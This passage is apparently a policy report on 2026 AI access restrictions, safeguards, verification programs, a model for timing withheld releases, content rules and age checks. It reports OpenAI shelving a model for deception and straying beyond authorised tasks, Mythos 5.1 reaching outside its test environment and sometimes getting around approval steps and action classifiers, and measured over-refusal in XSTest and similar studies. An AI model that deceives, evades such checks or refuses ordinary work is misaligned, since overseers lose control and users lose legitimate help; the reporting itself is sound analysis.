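The trade-off was worse for biologists, and the August change did little for them. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it remained unusable for professional research and drug development. Anthropic says its tests showed the model could give a malicious user abilities they "could not find anywhere else", and that harmful and useful work can look alike. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from late August, offers university laboratories special plans and project credits but keeps researchers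 in biology and chemistry on the weaker Opus models.

### Finding flaws without exploiting them

Security workers had similar complaints. One practitioner told SecurityBrief that ordinary defensive terms, such as "impact analysis" and the catalogue numbers of known flaws, often triggered a fallback. The practitioner found a much higher rate of false alarms than the "roughly 5%" Anthropic had supposedly reported. That figure seems to be the share of all sessions with any fallback, so it is a poor guide to the rate in security sessions.

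On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model's hacking safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. Some of that drop comes from a policy change, because Anthropic no longer blocks requests to look for software flaws. The company did not say how much came from better classification.

| Request or requirement | Fable 5 in June | Fable 5.1 in September |
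| --- | --- | --- |
| Explain a lab result | Usually diverted to an older model | Usually answered |
| Help with virology or drug design | Diverted | Diverted; vetted scientists may get Mythos |
| Find flaws in source code | Often diverted | Allowed |
| Write an exploit, or test a system by attacking it | Diverted | Diverted; vetted defenders may get fewer blocks |
| Look for flaws in software without its source code | Diverted | Diverted |
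| Let Anthropic keep requests for 30 days | Required | Waived for eligible businesses |

The jailbreak that led to the June export controls involved getting Fable 5 to find flaws. By September, any customer could openly ask the model to do this. In Anthropic's earlier tests, weaker models had found the same flaws, which suggests that the new policy matches the real risk better than the June order did.

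Someone can still get around the line between finding and exploiting flaws by using Fable 5.1 to find a flaw and then asking an open model to write the attack. GLM-5.3 had written attacks cheaply for Firefox when it started from published fixes. The block on scanning software without its source code presumably rests on the idea that people who lack the code probably didn't write the program. But defenders also have to check software they bought from someone else.

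Anthropic loosened these limits while the underlying model was getting better at hacking. According to its system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because of that improvement, but expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch. A more accurate classifier can be more cautious and still wrongly block fewer requests. Fable 5.1 was still more likely than Opus 5 to block a request.

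Customers' complaints probably affected when Anthropic loosened its safeguards. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had said in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve the safeguards, so it might have loosened them eventually anyway.

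The same release tightened the protection against copying. Developers with new API accounts can no longer edit Claude's side of a conversation while keeping the record of its earlier reasoning. Distillers had used such edits to extract that reasoning. The change serves both Anthropic's commercial and safety interests, and few ordinary customers lose anything.

Two outside organisations and the testing company Gray Swan attacked the new hacking safeguards before release, and Anthropic found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute was apparently not involved. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* includes a headline reporting that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the first time it had excluded the institute from pre-release testing.

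### Privacy for businesses and exceptions for vetted users

Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* recounts that customers had also objected to the 30-day retention rule. Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system it developed with more than 100 customers. The records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, automated monitoring checks them there, and the customer's own staff normally do any human review. This protects a hospital's confidentiality well, but it is less effective against misuse by a customer's own managers.

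The system was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible businesses use Fable 5.1 with no retention in the meantime. In June it had argued that it needed the records to catch attackers who split a project into harmless-looking requests. Anthropic evidently decided it could do without the records for a few months if it already knew the customer.

Vetted users can get exemptions from some of the remaining blocks. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives approved professionals access to Mythos with safeguards suited to biological research and leaves the other safeguards on. By September the program had only its first participants, and Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to American organisations. The Cyber Verification Program offers similar access to security teams, starting with the weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

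Anthropic also shared some of Mythos's capabilities without letting customers prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how a business customer can choose code for Mythos to scan. The customer receives a list of flaws, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch. Customers can't ask Mythos to turn a flaw into an attack because they don't write the prompt.

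This is a sensible compromise that could reach far more defenders than case-by-case vetting, but it relies on customers scanning only their own code. A list of flaws in a popular open-source program would also help an attacker, even with fixes attached, because many users install fixes late.

By November the basic arrangement was the same, but entry was easier. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has safeguards for hacking and biology. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the two programmes, which Anthropic says it has recently expanded. Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so vetting rather than price separates the two groups of users. Anthropic keeps Mythos requests for 30 days by default but exempts some security customers who already had a no-retention agreement.

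OpenAI also has a separate model for security work, GPT-6 Cyber. In Anthropic's comparison of hacking ability, it scored 61% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, but the gap means little because each company's models faced different tasks. Most of the other comparisons include GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model.

### A model withheld for its own conduct

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers and users intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards.

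Vetting customers cannot stop a model from going beyond its instructions. If it did so after a trusted hospital gave it access to records, the hospital would still be exposed. The availability of an open model that can do the same work doesn't help either, because the concern is how this particular model behaves when an honest customer uses it. The obvious remedies are to retrain the model, limit what it can access, or drop it.

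The decision also looks less self-serving than most restrictions, since OpenAI delayed its own sales and gained no protection against rivals. A company might still make the same choice to avoid an embarrassing failure. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers seem to have waited only a little longer for a new model.

Companies had no common standard for how much misbehaviour to accept in a model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it reported that the model was much less likely than Mythos 5 to reach outside its test environment when given an impossible task. The model could still sometimes get around approval steps and the classifiers meant to check its actions, which Anthropic judged acceptable. Without comparable tests, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's standard was stricter or its model was worse.

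### Did the restrictions delay harm?

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

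Supporters of restriction can argue that if the attacks were not new in kind, perhaps few criminals had anything like Mythos, while critics can reply that the criminals didn't need it. The resold access shows that some people were getting past account checks, though the report does not establish which models they reached.

The timing is also inconclusive. Open models trailed closed ones in hacking by roughly four to seven months, so a model close to April's Mythos Preview might have become downloadable between August and November, the period in which the rise in attacks began. But attacks that ordinary precautions would stop are poor evidence that Mythos-level skill had spread, and criminals learning to use older models could easily have caused the same rise.

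Evidence that defenders used their head start is mixed too. By November, open-source maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. But Microsoft, one of the first Glasswing partners, fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). That fits the earlier pattern in which organisations with paid staff and control of their own code fixed flaws fastest, though it doesn't show how many of the flaws only a restricted model could have found.

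Restrictions also hindered defenders at least once. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in by OpenAI's models. The team needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models refused, and nobody has published how long the refusals delayed the work.

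The restrictions may have kept the strongest hacking tools from many criminals for some months. AI-assisted attacks still rose, and nobody can observe how many there would have been without the restrictions.

### Working out who is delayed

Commey's paper attempts to replace the general claim that withholding a model "buys time" with a calculation of who gains that time. The calculation starts with a laboratory that already has a dual-use model. The laboratory can keep the model hosted, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any. The paper ranks these policies by their effect on society, and the best policy for society may not be the one that earns the laboratory the most.

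When a model is restricted, sophisticated adversaries such as spy agencies and organised criminals can try to steal weights, copy a hosted model, buy resold access or use a foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are scattered across many organisations, and some lack the money or expertise to find a substitute.

Under restriction, adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. If a group's rate is λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years. The expected time it spends with the ability, counting later years for less, is

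A = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

where ρ is the rate at which later years lose value. A rises with λ, which gives the paper's main proposition: restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

In Commey's illustrative baseline, restriction delays access for both adversaries and defenders, but it delays defenders more. The yearly rate of gaining access, λ, is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With a discount rate, ρ, of 0.35, adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders about 1.90, compared with 2.86 for each group if access were immediate.

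A second calculation shows how much ability publishing a model adds after a fixed time t. A group that would have found a substitute by then gains nothing, so the expected gain is the model's usefulness to the group multiplied by the chance that the group would still have no substitute, e^(−λt). The next table gives the results for one year, with a defender's full gain from the model set to 1.

| Case | Adversaries' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Gain to adversaries | Gain to defenders |
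| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline rates, equal usefulness | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find substitutes much faster | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Adversaries are faster, and the model is five times as useful to them | 6 months | 2 years | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the first case, publishing the model helps defenders more than adversaries. In the second, it helps adversaries nearly four times as much as defenders, because defenders could mostly manage without the model. The third shows that publishing can help adversaries more, even when they are faster, if they have much better uses for the model.

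None of this covers opportunistic attackers, who are the best reason for restriction in the model. If they had no substitute before publication, they would gain almost the full benefit from it. But the British report of criminals using cheap open models suggests that many do have substitutes, even if weaker ones.

The model also gives the chance that a defender who receives early access is protected before either an adversary finds a substitute or the laboratory publishes the weights. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ and the early-access period lasts τ years, it is

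P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose adversaries need six months on average, which is about the lag of open models in hacking. The formula then gives these results:

| Defender's average time to deploy protection | Early-access period | Chance of being protected first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 6 months | 26% |
| 1 year | 1 year | 32% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 43% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 63% |

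Doubling the early-access period helps the slow defender only a little, while halving the time it takes to deploy protection helps a lot. If the assumptions are roughly right, paying people to check and install patches helps more than keeping the model private for longer. Anthropic's August announcement of $35 million in model credits for open-source security only partly fits this conclusion, because credits pay for more AI work, but the shortage in May was of people.

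Commey then adds to the calculation the benefits of access, casual misuse and the permanent harm of publishing something that nobody can withdraw. At the baseline values, giving defenders early access before publication scores best, narrowly ahead of publishing immediately with safeguards. The best early-access period is 1.72 years, but the calculation allowed at most two years, so that length is not a recommendation.

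Publishing with safeguards comes out best in 44% of the 2,048 combinations of assumptions, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publishing with few safeguards in 7%. These are shares of the chosen combinations, not probabilities that a policy is right. Permanent control's share falls to 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and rises to 32% with a wider one. It also does far better when casual misuse is assumed to be high and far worse when access is assumed to bring large benefits, so running the model won't settle disagreements about those two assumptions.

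For this report, the basic model's largest omission is that adversaries and defenders can get a substitute at the same time. It assumes that each group finds substitutes independently, but when a company publishes a strong open model, both can download it on the same day. Defenders may still fall behind if they are slower to put it to use. The basic model also treats a substitute as either adequate or not, although an open model may be good at finding flaws and bad at carrying out a long attack. It leaves out leaks from the selected defenders, which had already happened with Mythos Preview, and does not separately represent the risk that a provider spies on users or suddenly withdraws its AI model. Nobody has measured how long each group takes to find a substitute, so the numbers are illustrative and cannot be used to decide a particular case.

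### Keeping restrictions within bounds

The August and September changes show that a company will sometimes narrow its own restrictions, especially when paying customers can take their work elsewhere. Research biologists, a smaller group, were still waiting for similar changes. Groups like them would benefit most from an outside limit on restrictions.

Published criteria are the easiest limit to defend. Commey suggests that a decision to withhold a model should name the groups affected, estimate each group's chance of getting the ability if the model is released and if it is withheld, and list the evidence that would reopen the question. A company or government could publish most of this without revealing its dangerous test questions. Officials had not published it for the US framework, so their decisions were hard to contest.

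An expiry date would force whoever restricts a model to justify the restriction again, but the date could fall before or after defenders finish their repairs. Commey would tie early access to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems, but some maintainers patch so slowly that milestones alone could keep a model restricted for years. A date that the company can extend only by publishing its progress seems better than either. New foreign weights, a sharp fall in running costs or a failure to deliver promised repairs should prompt an earlier review.

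Lifting restrictions on a model automatically once an equally capable one is freely available follows directly from the idea of marginal risk. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule included a version of this policy, exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. A company that hosts its model could lift a block under such a policy without publishing the weights, so it could restore the block if it had misjudged.

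It is hard to decide what counts as equal and as free. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is free to download, but the company recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which few clinics or small criminal groups own. A fair comparison would use the blocked task and the cheapest way for an ordinary person to get it done, including hosting services. The least careful developer could also end up setting the standard for everyone. For biology, automatic review would be safer than automatic release, because a mistake could kill many more people than most mistakes involving hacking.

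A security team in the middle of an intrusion can't wait a week for an appeal. Commey proposes that companies approve certain responders in advance and give them an emergency mode for a specific case, with an isolated workspace, records that nobody can alter undetected and a review afterwards. A stolen login would be a serious risk. Defenders could instead keep a tested open model on their own machines, as Hugging Face in effect did.

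*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the most ambitious proposal, would have regulators instead of developers decide who gets access, by sorting systems into three tiers. People could use small teaching models anonymously and download their weights. Stronger research models would require more identification the more capable they were. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable systems, and nobody could download them.

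The regulator would judge a system by its abilities, its independence from human supervision, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. It would then place the system in the highest tier that any of these indicates. This cautious rule could cover many systems. A model with otherwise ordinary abilities would move towards the top tier if it ran for long periods with authority over outside actions.

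If a regulator made the decision, companies would no longer be tempted to call a commercial restriction a safety measure. But unequal blame would still make officials too cautious, so the regulator would need published criteria, deadlines and an appeals process of its own. It would also need a legal right to test models. The paper proposes that bodies such as national AI safety institutes certify the tiers, but Anthropic could reportedly leave the British institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 by not granting it access.

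## 2020 to 2026: rules on what models may say

Companies limited what hosted models could write years before they blocked requests about hacking or biology. OpenAI's first serious dispute over such a limit, in 2021, concerned a text-adventure game. Since then, OpenAI has dropped several of its rules on controversial content for adults, while governments have added rules on political content, fake sexual images and conversations with children. The rules about children increasingly require companies to work out every user's age.

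### AI Dungeon

The Utah start-up Latitude launched AI Dungeon in December 2019 (Simonite, 2021, *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker*). A player typed what their character did or said, and an OpenAI model wrote the next part of the story. In summer 2020, OpenAI gave Latitude early access to a stronger model and used the game in its marketing.

In spring 2021, a new monitoring system revealed that some players of Latitude's game AI Dungeon were getting it to write sexual scenes involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act at once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was not a difficult content moderation decision, according to a copy of an article in the AI Incident Database.

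Latitude agreed with the aim, but its implementation angered players. AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* explains that Latitude could either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's, which did not allow topics such as sex or fantasy violence. Latitude rushed out its own because it feared OpenAI would shut the game down. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Text adventure game community in chaos over moderators reading their erotica*, Latitude admitted that it had not warned players.

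AI Dungeon's filter flagged an "8-year-old laptop". TechSpot's *Machine learning text adventure AI Dungeon now censored* gives another example, in which a player asked about a "green-jacket-wearing British boy". The filter apparently reacted to words for ages and children regardless of the rest of the sentence.

Latitude also planned to have people read flagged stories, and many players used the game to write private sexual fiction about adults. In May someone posted about 100 excerpts from players' stories on 4chan. Latitude traced them to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. OpenAI had shared some of the game's data for this work without Latitude's knowledge.

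In August, Latitude and OpenAI agreed on a looser approach, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021). Latitude's own models would answer requests that set off OpenAI's filter, so those requests would no longer stop the game. Anthropic adopted a similar fallback for Fable 5 five years later, although Latitude's purpose was to get around a filter it considered too broad.

Latitude later stopped moderating private single-player stories. AI Dungeon now generates several possible continuations and shows one that passes a filter against sexual content involving children. Nobody reviews the story, and the player faces no penalty. This protects privacy and makes false positives nearly harmless, but the company won't notice someone who keeps trying to get past the filter.

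### One company's rules since 2021

OpenAI's policy page includes a log of changes since February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tools to write tweets or Instagram posts. In late 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and wait for approval, and relied on monitoring instead. The next table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) with its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November.

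| Subject | February 2023 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content for adults | General ban, which also covered dating apps | No general ban; bans on sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content |
| Hate | Ban on generating hateful content | Bans on harassment, threats and hate-based violence |
| Political campaigning and lobbying | Ban | Ban |
| Military and intelligence work | Ban on "military and warfare" | Ban on weapons; other national security work needs OpenAI's approval |
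| Legal advice | No tailored advice unless a qualified person reviews it | No tools that give others such advice without a licensed professional's involvement |
| Minors | Ban on content that exploits or harms children | Additional bans, for example on promoting unhealthy dieting to minors |
| Training rival models | Not in this policy | Ban, with a detailed list of prohibited methods |

The policy has therefore become looser about offensive messages and stricter about children and competitors. Some of the new rules probably came from Europe. The current policy bans social scoring, inferring people's emotions at work or school, and predicting crimes from personal traits alone. These bans closely match prohibitions in the EU's AI Act that took effect in February 2025. OpenAI revised its policy days before they took effect to "clarify prohibitions under applicable laws". The bans also apply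 to Americans, as Citron predicted for companies that run one service worldwide.

OpenAI's military ban restricted how its models could be used rather than what they could say, but its removal shows how a fixed rule can become a private decision. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported that the company removed the words "military and warfare" in January 2024 without announcing it. OpenAI said it wanted a clearer policy and hoped to work on projects such as cybersecurity tools for the Pentagon's research agency. The published ban had clearly excluded armies, but now an agency has to ask OpenAI, which weighs the partner, the purpose and the safeguards case by case.

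OpenAI has kept its campaigning ban through every rewrite of its rules. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* justifies the ban by saying that the public and governments need more time to adapt to AI. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to write emails or texts to voters at scale, even if someone checks each one before sending it. The ban is fairly easy to defend as a speech rule because it applies regardless of which side a message supports. But it hurts a volunteer group with no staff more than a party that can pay writers.

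A model's behavior can differ from the company's written policy. When OpenAI reworded its rule on professional advice in October 2025, some lawyers celebrated it as a ban on legal advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) found that ChatGPT still drafted contracts when asked.

### "Intellectual freedom" and the adult mode

In February 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec to endorse "intellectual freedom". The new version said models should help people explore controversial subjects from several viewpoints and not steer them towards an opinion. OpenAI kept the limits on dangerous instructions. The change came a few weeks after President Trump took office, and OpenAI denied making it to please the new administration.

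In October Altman applied the same principle to sex, saying that ChatGPT would "treat adult users like adults" and allow erotica for people whose age it had verified. OpenAI planned to launch the feature in December, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).

OpenAI's product for generating sexual content had several problems. Models trained on data with sexual content also wrote about illegal acts, and this was hard to filter out. Advisers worried that users would form unhealthy attachments. Some investors thought the product had too little upside to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time.

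ChatGPT's option for adult content still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). ChatGPT therefore still restricts adult content, although OpenAI's policy contains no general ban on it.

### Measuring refusals

In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues built XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for comparison. One of the safe questions is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused about 6%. Without Meta's standard instructions to the model, Llama 2's full refusals fell to about 14%, so much of the unnecessary refusal came from a few lines of text that Meta could easily have changed.

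XSTest measures refusals that nobody wants, such as refusing the Python question. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, studied refusals to express controversial opinions. In early 2024 it put 140 requests to leading chatbots, which refused about 40% of them. All the chatbots declined to write a post against transgender women competing in women's sports, but most would write one in favour. The 40% partly reflects the think tank's choice of requests. The difference between the two posts is more troubling, because a chatbot that will argue only one side is favouring a viewpoint as well as being unhelpful.

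The think tank's October 2025 report compared eight models and found them generally more likely to handle controversial requests than the chatbots of 2024. It ranked xAI's Grok 4 as the most open and Alibaba's Qwen3 as the most restrictive.

SpeechMap, a public project by a pseudonymous developer, tests whether models will write criticism and political arguments, using other AI models to judge the responses. In April 2025 Grok 3 complied with 96.2% of the requests, while the average for all models was 71.3%. OpenAI's models had become less likely to answer political requests over time. GPT-4.1, released two months after the company endorsed intellectual freedom, was slightly more permissive than the OpenAI models just before it but less permissive than one from 2024.

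Companies have since replaced nearly all these models, so the figures show a trend up to 2025, not how current models behave. The two studies of political speech also have no unsafe questions like XSTest's, so a model that answers everything would get a perfect score, whether its developer had thought carefully about free expression or hadn't added safeguards.

### China's standard for refusals

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or undermines national unity. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

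Under a technical standard published in February 2024, a company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second group must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture.

This has the same structure as XSTest, with the government deciding which questions are unsafe. A model that refuses every political question fails, so developers have to teach it approved answers to some of them. That would explain why DeepSeek, according to Anthropic, used Claude to produce politically safe replies.

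In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused to answer 36% and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Some of the difference could come from training on Chinese text that was already censored, so the study cannot show how much of it the 2023 rules caused.

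Refusal rates also depend heavily on the questions. The testing company Promptfoo wrote 1,360 prompts about subjects it expected China to censor, and DeepSeek's R1 refused about 85% of them. Foreign users can undo much of this censorship because DeepSeek publishes its weights, but people in China who use the hosted service can't. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions.

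### "Woke AI" and federal contracts

On 23 July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral, which means not favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's examples included an image generator that had changed the race of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. If a vendor breaks these terms, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for decommissioning the model.

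The order applies only to what the government buys, and says officials should be hesitant to regulate models sold to private customers. Its requirement is light compared with China's test. Guidance issued in December 2025 let vendors comply mostly by providing documents, such as usage policies and model descriptions, and discouraged agencies from demanding the weights.

It could still affect everyone else. A company that doesn't want to maintain a separate model for the government may adjust the one it sells to the public. The order is also less neutral than its title for the principle suggests, because it names only one ideology as an example of bias. If a later president replaced "DEI" with a dogma of the right, companies would have to satisfy the opposite demand using the same contract terms. (How far the US Constitution allows officials to do this is a separate question.)

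### Sexual deepfakes and Grok

Rules against fake sexual images of real people have much wider support, because the images have identifiable victims. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI. From May 2026 it also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. These provisions deal with publication and do not stop a company from offering a model that makes the images.

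That gap became obvious around New Year 2026, when users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* notes that users also did this to pictures of children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

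On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which mainly gave the company a record of who was using it. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, followed by Malaysia and then the Philippines. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. All three countries had lifted their blocks by early February after xAI promised better safeguards. Regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations without blocking the service.

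The national blocks were crude because they stopped harmless uses of Grok, such as a student in Jakarta asking about algebra, along with the making of sexual images. But xAI changed the product within days of the blocks, after being slow to act on complaints alone. Earlier studies of fake sexual images covered open models, which nobody could recall after release. xAI hosted Grok, so it could have added the safeguard before releasing it.

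Creating such images became an offence in Britain in February 2026. In principle, the law covers people who make them at home with an open model, though the police would first have to find out.

### Working out who is a child

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, ended open-ended chat for users under 18 on 25 November 2025, after several families sued over suicides or self-harm by their children. Teenagers could still use the service to make things such as stories and videos. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes one of the cases behind such measures, that of Juliana, a girl from Colorado who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

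OpenAI chose to keep teenagers as users but limit what its model says to them. When Altman announced the plans in September 2025, he wrote that the company would "prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom" for teenagers, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI is building a ChatGPT for teens* (2025). If OpenAI could not confidently estimate someone's age, it would treat them as under 18.

OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains the system the company introduced in January. A model estimates a user's age from signals such as how long the account has existed, when the user is active and what age they gave. Users estimated to be under 18 see graphic violence less often and cannot have sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, among other restrictions. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can send a selfie to Persona, an identity verification company.

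With a 10% error rate, half the people given the teenage version could be adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and the system is wrong about 10% of both minors and adults. It will give 10 minors the adult version, and it will give the teenage version to 90 minors and 90 adults. OpenAI can miss fewer minors by treating more doubtful cases as children, but then more adults will have to send selfies.

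In August 2026 OpenAI launched a fuller version, ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the model should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Lauren Jonas, the company's head of youth and families, argued in Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) that teenagers without a safe space would go to a less safe model. This marginal-risk argument is plausible when other chatbots are easy to reach, and it also serves OpenAI's interest in gaining teenage customers.

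### State and federal age laws

In February 2026 no US state required everyone to verify their age before using AI in general, according to the Age Verification Providers Association's *State laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills that state legislators introduced that year.

By 1 September, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that the laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force and that the other nine would take effect in 2027. Most cover chatbots that behave like people. They commonly require companies to tell users they are talking to AI, protect minors and respond to signs of a crisis.

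In California, for example, the requirements grew quickly. The state's first law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to block sexual content for minors and to remind minors to take breaks (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, saying it might lead companies to ban minors altogether. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, which requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

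Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* puts SB 1119 and the bill Newsom had vetoed in the same category, bills that protect minors from manipulative features. It puts the earlier law in a narrower category that covers only extreme harms. The package Newsom signed in September also limited the length of chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

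New York followed in October with a law that bars 12 kinds of unsafe chatbot feature for minors, including pretending to be human and encouraging self-harm. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies must offer several ways to check age, including at least one that does not require government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards.

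Congress moved more slowly, so the main age requirements still come from the states. The House passed a package of child-safety measures on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that the Senate had different versions of some of them. A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some covering chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. A separate Senate bill, the GUARD Act, would bar companies from offering companion chatbots to minors.

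McQue found that technology companies, including Google, were helping to write safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. If a law covers a small company's companion app but exempts a larger company's general assistant that teenagers use in the same way, it will protect few teenagers and help the larger company.

### Do the protections work?

The most detailed test so far is Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The child-safety group ran more than 4,000 prompts on ChatGPT, roughly half before the August launch and half after. Child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts should lead the model to suggest help, such as a crisis line or a doctor.

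The model still refused explicit sexual roleplay after the launch, but in crisis conversations it failed to suggest help in more than one in four cases where the psychiatrists thought it should. Testers also registered accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT they were 13. Its replies acknowledged the stated age, but OpenAI's system never moved the accounts to the teenage version during many days of testing.

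Parents can ask OpenAI to alert them to signs of danger. Testers created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked them to parents and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but no alerts arrived. Over several weeks of the main tests, they received four alerts, one of them three days after the first serious message. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, but the testers did not say how many.

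The group rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. The crisis failures justify serious concern, but the study can't show whether the new version made things better or worse, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The group also didn't measure how often its raters agreed. According to Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute*, AI companies help fund the group's testing institute. This makes the harsh verdict somewhat more credible.

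More alerts to parents would not always protect a child. One of the testers' fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and alerting him could have put her in more danger. A crisis line is a safer default in such a case because the teenager can decide whom to tell.

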